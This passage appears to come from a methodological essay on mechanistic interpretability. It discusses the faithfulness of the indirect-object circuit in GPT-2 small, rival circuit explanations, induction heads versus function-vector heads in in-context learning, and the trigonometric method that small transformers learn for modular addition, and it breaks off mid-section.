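For example, the circuit without any S-inhibition heads has a logit difference of 0.24. Keeping one of the four raises this to 1.01, so that head scores 0.77, or 22% of 3.56. Keeping a different one raises it only to 0.43. Every head in the circuit scored at least 1%, but two of the backup heads scored barely more, changing the logit difference from 0.41 to 0.45. A critic could reasonably ask whether an explanation of what the network normally does should include a head whose effect is so small and appears only after researchers have removed many others.

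### Heads that take over after ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once. Path patching had identified the name movers as the heads that contribute most directly to the right answer, but ablating them reduced the logit difference by only 5%. After the ablation, the negative name movers lowered the recipient's logit less than before, and one even began to help. Heads that had contributed a little became the main contributors.

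Wang and colleagues selected eight of these as backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both people and copied both names, and two attended mainly to the giver. They suggest, but did not test, that the cause might be dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

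An invented example shows why this matters for inferring a part's role. Suppose the name movers contribute 3.0 to a logit difference of 3.5 and the backup heads contribute 0.5. If ablating the name movers raises the backup heads' contribution to 3.3, the logit difference falls by only 0.2. A researcher who saw only this result would conclude that the name movers hardly matter, although they supply six-sevenths of the difference in the intact network. An ablation measures how well the network performs without a part, including any compensation by other parts. To measure what the part contributes when nothing is missing, researchers need a method that holds the other parts fixed, such as path patching.

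The reverse mistake is to assume that the backup heads normally do what they do after the ablation. Whether they belong in the circuit depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. They are a minor part of the explanation of why an intact network answers "Mary", but they are essential to explaining why it still does so after damage to its name movers.

### When both names occur twice

Wang and colleagues used their account to predict where the network would go wrong. If it relies on repetition, a second mention of the recipient should cause errors. In one of their test passages, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone. The network has to name the recipient. As a control, they wrote passages in which the middle sentence mentioned the giver instead.

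| Sentences | Average logit difference | Giver ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the recipient | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The extra sentence doesn't change who gives the milk to whom, so a network that followed events should do about equally well whichever person had a good day. The results are the study's best evidence that repetition affects the network's choice, but the three-step algorithm doesn't fully explain them either. It discards both names when both are repeated, yet the network still favoured the recipient about three times in four.

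Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated how it does so. They wrote 200 prompts of each of three kinds. The second kind adds a sentence such as "Mary was happy" and the third adds another, such as "Mary sat on a bench". They ran the full network, Wang and colleagues' circuit, and an extended circuit that they found for each new kind of prompt:

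| Mentions of the recipient | Full network | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The original circuit did much better than the network it was supposed to explain. With three mentions of the recipient, its logit difference was 2.6 times the network's. It fails as an explanation of the network because it does not reproduce the network's drop in performance on these prompts.

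Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the way researchers isolate a circuit. In the original circuit, only the giver's second mention has an intact route into the duplicate token heads. Replacing everything else with averages removes the information that the recipient's name is also repeated, so the remaining heads always receive the right name to suppress. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the label for the giver's second mention, and describe it as a by-product of the knockout procedure. But in the full network, one S-inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

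The extended circuits restore the missing routes. They use the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, and add 10 connections for each extra mention of the recipient. Their logit differences are between 75% and 80% of the full network's. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. This is fair if they mean that the same heads remain important, but the three-step algorithm doesn't generalize, since it gives no answer for these prompts.

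How the network chooses between two repeated names is still mostly unexplained, and Nainani and colleagues left a closer study to future work. They found that the network does better when the recipient comes first, and that one previous token head attends much more to whichever name came first. Two of the S-inhibition heads also attend mostly to the second mention of the giver, even in the full network.

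Other studies suggest that the behaviour varies even among ordinary prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Franco and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, and that these circuits fell into families by prompt template. It also cites a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the original circuit failed systematically on some harmless-looking inputs.

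### How the score depends on the test

The 87% faithfulness score depends on several choices about how to test a circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test of Wang and colleagues' circuit while varying these choices.

Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit in terms of connections between heads at particular positions, so ablating connections arguably tests their hypothesis most directly, but the median score with this method was well over 100%. Extending the ablation to every token position lowered the score. Replacing a head's output with its output on one three-name sentence, instead of an average, also lowered the score, although this difference was statistically significant only when Miller and colleagues ablated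 whole heads. The circuit scored higher when the giver came first in the sentence.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives

(3.0 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 0.5) = 89%.

Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives

(75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%.

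Either way, an average can hide large differences between prompts, and Miller and colleagues found such differences in the real circuit. The middle half of the scores for individual prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. A few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the network's own logit difference is close to zero. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual prompts.

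Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct way to test whether a connection belongs to a circuit. Their example is a tiny transformer that researchers had built to follow a known program. At each point in a text, it reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero destroys that information and ruins the output, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so by that test it doesn't belong. Both results are correct, but the tests measure different things, and which one a researcher wants depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

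The same goes for the Mary-and-John sentence. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes the network produce a name at all, and mean ablation for those who want only the choice between names. The ablation method is therefore part of what is being explained, and a description of the phenomenon should include it along with the measure and the range of sentences.

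Reported success rates for the behaviour also vary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small an accuracy of 79.7% on indirect object identification and describes about 80% as the expected level, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported. Different prompts and stricter scoring could each explain some of this gap. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as right if the recipient's name had a higher logit than the giver's, even if another word had a higher logit than both.

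### More than one circuit that fits

Even if researchers agree on the behaviour, the measure and the method of ablation, several circuits may pass the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this with simpler logical steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is, then combine the answers.

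Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that computed the function perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 possible readings of its neurons as logical steps consistent with their activity, which gives about 45,500 explanations in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons whose activity matched its steps under intervention. Both algorithms they tested had perfect matches, 159 in total. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they attribute different steps to the same network or put the same steps in different places.

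The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. This is a reason to hope that networks trained on more tasks have fewer rival explanations. But Méloux and colleagues did not test language models, and their circuits had to pass fewer tests than Wang and colleagues' did. When they applied their circuit search to the last layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits, they still found 3,209 valid circuits.

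Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar in real language models, with a more reassuring interpretation. They studied five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task, in which the model should continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D. They used an automated method to extract circuits separately for common tokens, rare tokens, two groups in between, and a mixed sample. Three extractions per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

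The circuits contained different connections, and circuits for rarer tokens were larger, but circuits from one group generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activity between groups and found it interchangeable. These results suggest that the models copy rare and common tokens by the same mechanism, even though the circuit diagrams differ. To check their methods, the researchers trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected that those networks used different mechanisms.

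They conclude that the automated method picks one of many equivalent sets of connections each time it runs. Their result covers connections between whole components, so finer differences could still exist. They also found that testing a circuit with every outgoing connection of its selected components, instead of only the connections the method had selected, inflated its accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Miller and colleagues had found the opposite for Wang and colleagues' circuit, where testing only the selected connections raised the score, so researchers can't apply a simple correction to published figures.

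These findings complicate a proposal in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025), which defines *circuit stability* as how consistently a model uses the same circuit across subtasks. In three case studies, Sun reports that circuit stability can predict aspects of generalization, such as whether a model copes with longer problems. If this holds up, a narrow circuit study could provide evidence about a broader capacity by showing whether the mechanism stays the same as the inputs change. But researchers would have to test whether the circuits can replace one another, because two circuits with different connections may do the same computation.

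Méloux and colleagues allow that several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is to predict or control a network. In the Mary-and-John circuit, someone can use the name movers to lower the network's confidence in "Mary" without knowing whether another circuit would pass the same tests. But anyone who claims to have found the algorithm the network uses needs to rule out the alternatives.

### Which explanandum the evidence supports

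In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers match claims to evidence by specifying the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the explanations their evidence can't tell apart. In their view, ablating a circuit shows how that ablation changes a model's behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the behaviour has a unique location in the network or that the result carries over to new prompts.

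By this standard, Wang and colleagues' evidence supports an explanation of one narrow behaviour, which is GPT-2 small's average preference for the recipient's name over the giver's on sentences from 15 templates that name the giver twice and the recipient once. They identify heads that produce most of this preference and show how those heads pass information to one another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible, and this claim does well on both counts. Nainani and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 89.5% on their own sample of such sentences, close to the original 87%. The explanation is still incomplete, because it doesn't account for the MLPs, the circuit fails some tests of completeness, and results vary between individual prompts.

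The evidence supports a weaker explanation for the wider family of sentences in which either name can be repeated. The same heads matter, and the extended circuits reproduce most of the network's average preference. But the explanation lacks the step that decides which repeated name to suppress, which is the main thing one would want explained for these sentences.

The evidence does not support the claim that the circuit explains how GPT-2 small keeps track of who did what. The mechanism responds to repeated words, and an irrelevant second mention of Mary makes the network much worse at choosing her. Other parts of the network may follow events to some extent, which could explain why it usually succeeds when both names occur twice. A simpler possibility is that the network avoids the last person named before the blank. This would work on every sentence in Wang and colleagues' templates and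 Nainani and colleagues' variations, because that person is always the giver.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate this kind of problem with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal which is which, but a magnet will. The original templates can't separate three rules that a network might follow, and repeating both names rules out only the first. Separating the other two takes a sentence in which the recipient is the last person named:

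| Sentence | Pick the name that occurs once | Avoid the person named last | Follow events |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to | No answer | Mary | Mary |
| When Mary and John went to the store, John saw that Mary was thirsty, so he gave a drink to | No answer | John | Mary |

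A preference for "Mary" in the third sentence would not be enough by itself, since a network might favour the first or last name. Researchers would need to vary the order of the names and who is thirsty, then check whether the 26 heads still account for the answers.

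## In-context learning, where one name covers several mechanisms

Wang and colleagues started with one kind of sentence, and later studies tested how far their explanation extended. Research on *in-context learning* started instead with a broad capacity, and researchers proposed one simple mechanism to explain most of it.

In-context learning is a model's ability to use material in its prompt to do better on what follows, without any change to its weights. For example, a model may continue "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo", although the prompt doesn't state the task. A model also gets better at predicting the name "Dursley" in a Harry Potter novel once the name has occurred a few times. Both count as in-context learning, but they may not have the same explanation.

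### Two measures that can disagree

The first measure is *few-shot accuracy*. Researchers give a model several worked examples of a task and a new question, and count how often it answers correctly.

The second uses ordinary text and the model's *loss*, which is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3, and 20% gives 1.6. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared the loss early and late in a text. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, call the result the *token-loss difference*:

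token-loss difference = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

Olsson and colleagues preferred this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, though they acknowledged that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours. Oddly, they found that after an early stage of training, the difference was about 0.4 in almost every model with more than one layer, including one with 13 billion parameters. (A difference of 0.4 means the right token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50.) The larger models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, before the measurement starts. A tiny model can therefore match a large one on this measure, although nobody would expect it to translate as well from a few examples.

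A model can even improve on this measure while predicting worse. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared a standard model with a *looped* one, which applies some of its layers more than once. The looped model's loss fell more between early and late tokens, but it was still higher than the standard model's at the end of the text. These invented numbers show how that can happen:

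| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Looped | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

The two measures therefore give us different things to explain. The token-loss difference averages over everything that makes later text easier to predict, including repeated names and phrases. Few-shot accuracy concerns particular tasks in an artificial format, and a model can't get "Cairo" by repeating a word from the prompt.

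### How an induction head continues a pattern

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later occurs again. An induction head makes B more likely to come next:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous token head adds information to the position of B that the preceding token was A.
2. At the second A, the induction head's query matches keys that carry the information "preceded by A". It therefore attends to B.
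3. The head copies B, which raises B's logit.

In the Harry Potter text, "The Dursleys" ends with the token "leys". After the name has appeared once, an induction head can predict "leys" from the tokens before it. The same rule can cause mistakes. Olsson and colleagues found that as induction heads formed, a model got worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

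The rule works whatever A and B are, so researchers can test for it with random tokens. They repeat a random sequence and check whether a head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and whether it raises the logit of that attended token. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by this behaviour, not by how a head produces it. In GPT-2 they saw evidence of a second method, in which an earlier head copies the position of the first A to the second A, and the induction head then attends to the position just after the first A.

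Their larger hypothesis was that heads in big models do a "fuzzy" version of the same thing, matching something similar to A and predicting something similar to B. For example, if the network represents an English sentence and its French translation in similar ways, then translating could be a form of copying. A mechanism for repetition might therefore explain few-shot learning too.

### Evidence in small and large models

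Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and carried out more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They rated each line of evidence for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing during training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
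| Changes to the architecture | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Induction heads that do abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| Knowledge of how the heads work | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Similarity between small and large models | – | – | Analogy |

The ablations are the best evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference seemed to come from induction heads. The result was less certain in small models with MLPs, because ablating a head can also disrupt how later MLPs process its output. There were no ablations for the large models.

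They also changed the architecture of some small models. A standard one-layer model can't form induction heads, because they need a previous token head in an earlier layer. When each token's key could include information from the token before it, one-layer models showed the improvement they otherwise lacked, and two-layer models showed it earlier in training. This is causal evidence that making induction heads easier to form brings the improvement forward. But induction heads may just be the simplest way to get the improvement, and larger models might have others.

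For large models, the case rests mainly on timing. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads appeared in the same period. Olsson and colleagues themselves suggested a confounder, which is that models may learn to combine attention heads across layers during this period, making many other mechanisms possible along with induction heads. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model over training, so the match in timing is less exact than it may look.

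The remaining direct evidence about large models was a few examples from a model with 40 layers. One head attended to the matching words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another helped with lists such as "March snake: 0" and "June grape: 1", in which the number depends on the categories of the two words. At the colon, about 65% of its attention went to earlier lines with the right pair of categories. Both heads also passed the test with random tokens. These examples make the fuzzy hypothesis plausible, but a few well-chosen heads can't show that such heads produce most in-context learning.

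Later research has strengthened the claim about small models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) tracks 19 quantities that summarise a minimal transformer during training, and attributes the fall in its loss to the formation of an induction head. This result doesn't support either of the two larger inferences, from small models to large ones and from predicting ordinary text to learning a task from examples.

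### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started from few-shot tasks and reached a different set of heads. They used more than 40 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital, and looked for parts of the network that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate one task, and record each head's average output at the last token.
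2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head, average the effects over tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effects.
5. Add up these heads' average outputs for a task. The sum is the task's *function vector*.

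Replacing a head's output in this way is a form of activation patching, and the rise in probability measures the head's indirect effect. Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest version of Llama 2.

To test a function vector, they added it to the running sum at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. They did this both with shuffled examples and with no examples at all. The accuracies are averages over six tasks:

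| Model | Shuffled examples | With vector | No examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures include only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten good examples. The 57.5% for GPT-J therefore means that the vector restored over half of the model's few-shot successes without any examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After a prompt of the form 'The word "x", means', the vector for opposites raised the share of GPT-J's continuations that contained the opposite of x from 1.5% to 55.2%.

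This is strong causal evidence that the vectors can make a model perform a task. But Todd and colleagues conclude that a vector triggers a procedure that the rest of the network carries out, partly because adding it in late layers had much less effect. A function vector can therefore help explain how a model identifies the task as "give the opposite", but it doesn't explain how the model finds the opposite of "hot". Todd and colleagues also say that function vectors are not yet a complete account of in-context learning.

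They also tried to build new vectors by arithmetic. From the vectors for three simpler tasks, they made one for naming the capital of the last country in a list:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

In GPT-J, this combined vector produced the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model was given ten examples. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word of a list into French, where the vector produced the right answer 6% of the time, compared with 45% with ten examples. So the parts of some tasks can be combined this way, but researchers can't assume this for every task.

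### The same ablations on both measures

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head directly in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and one Llama 2 model. In each model, they scored every head on how well it continued random repeated sequences and on how much it contributed to function vectors. They classed the top 2% of heads on the first score as induction heads and the top 2% on the second as function-vector heads.

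In seven of the models, no head was both an induction head and a function-vector head, and in the others the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models the function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

This correlation can mislead researchers who ablate heads. If a function-vector head is at the 92nd percentile for induction, ablating the top 10% of heads by induction score will remove it too, and any fall in few-shot accuracy will look like evidence that few-shot learning depends on induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, they removed the top heads on each score, from 1% to 20% of all heads. In the second, they did the same but spared any head in the top 2% on the other score. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average, and compared the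 results with removing random heads. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, and the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts.

In the first version, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. Removing function-vector heads reduced it further. The second version gave a clearer contrast:

| Heads removed, sparing the other group's top 2% | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
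|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | About the same effect as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger effect than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads | Large fall, especially in larger models | Smaller effect than induction heads, though the gap narrows with size |

In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. In the larger models, which heads mattered for in-context learning depended on the measure. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason their conclusion differs from earlier ones.

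A small effect from removing induction heads doesn't prove that they contribute nothing in an intact model, because other heads may take over when they are missing, as the backup heads did in the Mary-and-John circuit. And when researchers leave intact the heads that score highly on both measures, they can't tell which of the two functions makes those heads useful. The results do show that the larger models can keep most of their few-shot accuracy without many of their induction heads, while losing function-vector heads seriously reduces it.

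The distinction has been slow to spread. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) still summarises the 2022 work as evidence that induction heads are the primary mechanism, and cites a later ablation study by Crosbie and Shutova as support. Yin and Steinhardt, however, think such ablations probably removed some heads that also carry function vectors.

### Whether one kind of head grows out of the other

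Yin and Steinhardt also followed the seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the other direction.

They prefer the explanation that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model develop the more effective function-vector mechanism. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and the heads that seem to change might be doing both jobs, with lower induction scores because their attention is divided. Another complication is that few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did. Something else must have supported the early improvement,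 and induction heads are the obvious candidate.

Researchers have to intervene in training to find out whether induction is a necessary stage. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair of consecutive tokens that had already occurred in the text, so learning to copy would do little to lower the loss. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. After 5,000 steps, a normally trained model with 1 billion parameters could continue a repeated random sequence with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the model trained with the modified loss. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, reached 93.5%, so the choice of tokens caused the difference.

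They then tested the first two models on 34 few-shot tasks in which the model has to produce an answer instead of finding it in the prompt:

| Examples in the prompt | Normal training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Any examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Only examples whose answer differs from the right one | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so ordinary examples often include the right one by chance, and a model can benefit from copying it. When the examples did not include the right answer, the model that rarely copied did better.

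Its token-loss difference seemed to get worse during training, while the normal model's improved suddenly. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the measure using only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly. So most of the abrupt improvement that had linked induction heads to in-context learning was an improvement in copying.

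The experiment counts against the claim that a model needs the usual sudden appearance of strong induction heads before it can learn tasks from examples. It doesn't rule out every version of the stepping-stone idea, because the model with suppressed copying still had induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones. The main results also come from one training run of each kind, and accuracies were near 20%, so there was plenty of few-shot learning that neither model could do.

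### More than two mechanisms

Results from 2026 suggest that it is too simple to assign copying to induction heads and tasks to function vectors. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters choose between two labels, given up to twelve labelled examples. Some of the heads involved are "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class". They find earlier examples of the same class as the new item, whereas an ordinary induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the same token. This supports the fuzzy hypothesis for one family of few-shot tasks.

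The balance between the mechanisms also depends on how a model is built. Kapl and colleagues studied looped models and *grown* ones, which start training with a few layers and gain more by duplicating blocks of layers. In both kinds, removing the heads with the highest induction scores damaged few-shot performance and late-token prediction more than it did in a standard model, though function-vector heads still mattered. In the grown model, most of the strong induction heads descended from heads that were already induction heads early in training, so duplicating layers had spread them through the network.

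*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies four circuits, each of which carries out a different in-context algorithm. One uses a generalised induction head to extract statistics about which states follow which. Another recognises the task. The paper also notes that nobody had yet found the circuit in a large language model that produces and uses latent representations of tasks. So researchers can extract a function vector and show what it does, but they can't yet fully trace how a model gets from the examples to the vector and then to the answer.

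Copying itself also needs components other than induction heads when the right continuation depends on context. If A is followed by B in one kind of passage and by C in another, matching A alone does not determine which one to copy. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "context matching heads" that help select the right continuation. Removing them sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the same number of other heads reduced it much less.

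### What became of the broad claim

The evidence still supports the claim that induction heads produce most of the token-loss difference in small attention-only models. For larger models, it supports the weaker claim that induction heads contribute to this difference. They contributed more than function-vector heads in the models above 345 million parameters that Yin and Steinhardt tested, but nobody has shown that they account for most of the difference in the largest models.

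The failed claim is that induction heads, as identified by the random-token test, are the main mechanism of in-context learning in general, including few-shot learning in large models. Olsson and colleagues are only partly to blame. They defined in-context learning as falling loss, called their evidence "preliminary and indirect", and said which parts of it were correlational. But they also presented falling loss as the more general form of in-context learning and few-shot learning as a narrower view of it, so readers naturally assumed that whatever explained falling loss would explain much of few-shot learning.

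Philosophers would call the response to this failure reconstituting the phenomenon. One could suspect that researchers were just protecting an explanation by shrinking what it has to explain. To check, we can test whether the new division predicts anything. If copying and few-shot learning depend on different mechanisms, discouraging a model from copying should lower its token-loss difference and largely spare its few-shot accuracy. Şahin and colleagues found this when they kept the right answer out of the examples. Their result also meets Colaço's demand for evidence from behaviour, because it separates the two abilities by what the models could do and not only by which heads they used.

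So the original explanation failed for in-context learning as a whole, and finding out why showed that the name covers abilities that don't share one mechanism. This is a concrete case of the worry about cognitive ontology. "Few-shot learning" may have the same problem. Choosing between two labels seems to rely partly on matching an item to earlier examples of its class, while giving a word's opposite relies on a procedure already in the network, which the examples only select. A model could be good at one task and poor at the other, and an average over 19 or 34 tasks would hide the difference.

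## Arithmetic, where the function is known in advance

One difficulty with in-context learning was that nobody had specified exactly what a model with this ability should output. For addition and multiplication, the correct output is defined for every input. If knowing what a network computes were enough to work out how it does so, arithmetic should be the easiest case.

### Addition on a circle

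The simplest case is *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock, it is 1 o'clock. Adding modulo P means adding the numbers, dividing by P and keeping the remainder, called the residue. Only P² pairs of inputs exist, so researchers can test them all.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113. Their main network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered these correctly but did badly on the other 70% until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization *grokking*.

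Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the network had learned:

1. Turn each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/P. The number a gets the angle wa, which the network represents by cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding P to a adds k full turns, so the wrapping takes care of itself.
2. Add the angles, using two identities from trigonometry:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
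   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. Score each possible answer c with a third identity:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
4. Do this for several frequencies and add up the scores.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. When P is prime and k is between 1 and P − 1, this happens in step 3 only if a + b − c is a multiple of P, which makes c the right residue. Step 3 is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for any given c, so the weights can contain them and the network only has to take a weighted sum. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

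To add 3 and 6 modulo 7 with k = 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. The angle for 3 is 154.3°, with cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434. The angle for 6 is 308.6°, with cosine 0.623 and sine −0.782. Step 2 gives

cos(w(3 + 6)) = (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.22
sin(w(3 + 6)) = (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) = 0.97

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is the angle for 2. The scores confirm that 2 is the answer:

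| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, 2 leads its neighbours by only 0.38. With all three frequencies it leads every other answer by 3.5.

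Extra frequencies matter much more modulo 113, where a single frequency would put the right answer ahead by only 0.0015. The network relied on five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 8 above and 8 below the right one, and each scores 0.998. At k = 35, those two answers are almost opposite the right one on the circle and score −0.99.

### How good the evidence is

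The evidence that the network uses this method is unusually strong. A formula with five fitted numbers, one for each frequency, accounts for 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else from the logits, the loss fell by 70%, so the discarded part had been slightly harmful. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

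The network's training history shows why correct answers on a fixed set of inputs are a poor target for explanation. The network first memorised its training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its performance on both training and test pairs hardly changed, but its answers to the training pairs depended increasingly on the five frequencies. Two mechanisms thus produced the same correct answers at different times. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the general method well before its test results improved, and that the improvement came as it lost what it had memorised.

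Knowing the function helped researchers confirm this mechanism, because they could list every input and check how each neuron's activity varied with a, b and a + b, but it did not help them predict the mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) says that people might do modular addition with simple carries, and that researchers understood the network's strategy only in retrospect.

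### A second method for the same function

Researchers who found the method in one network couldn't assume that another would use it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They call the method above the *Clock*, and found that some networks use a different one, the *Pizza*.

A Pizza network also starts by placing the numbers on circles, but then it averages the two points. The average is the midpoint of the straight line between them, somewhere inside the circle. All pairs with the same residue have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying that line. Ignoring order, four pairs give 2 modulo 7:

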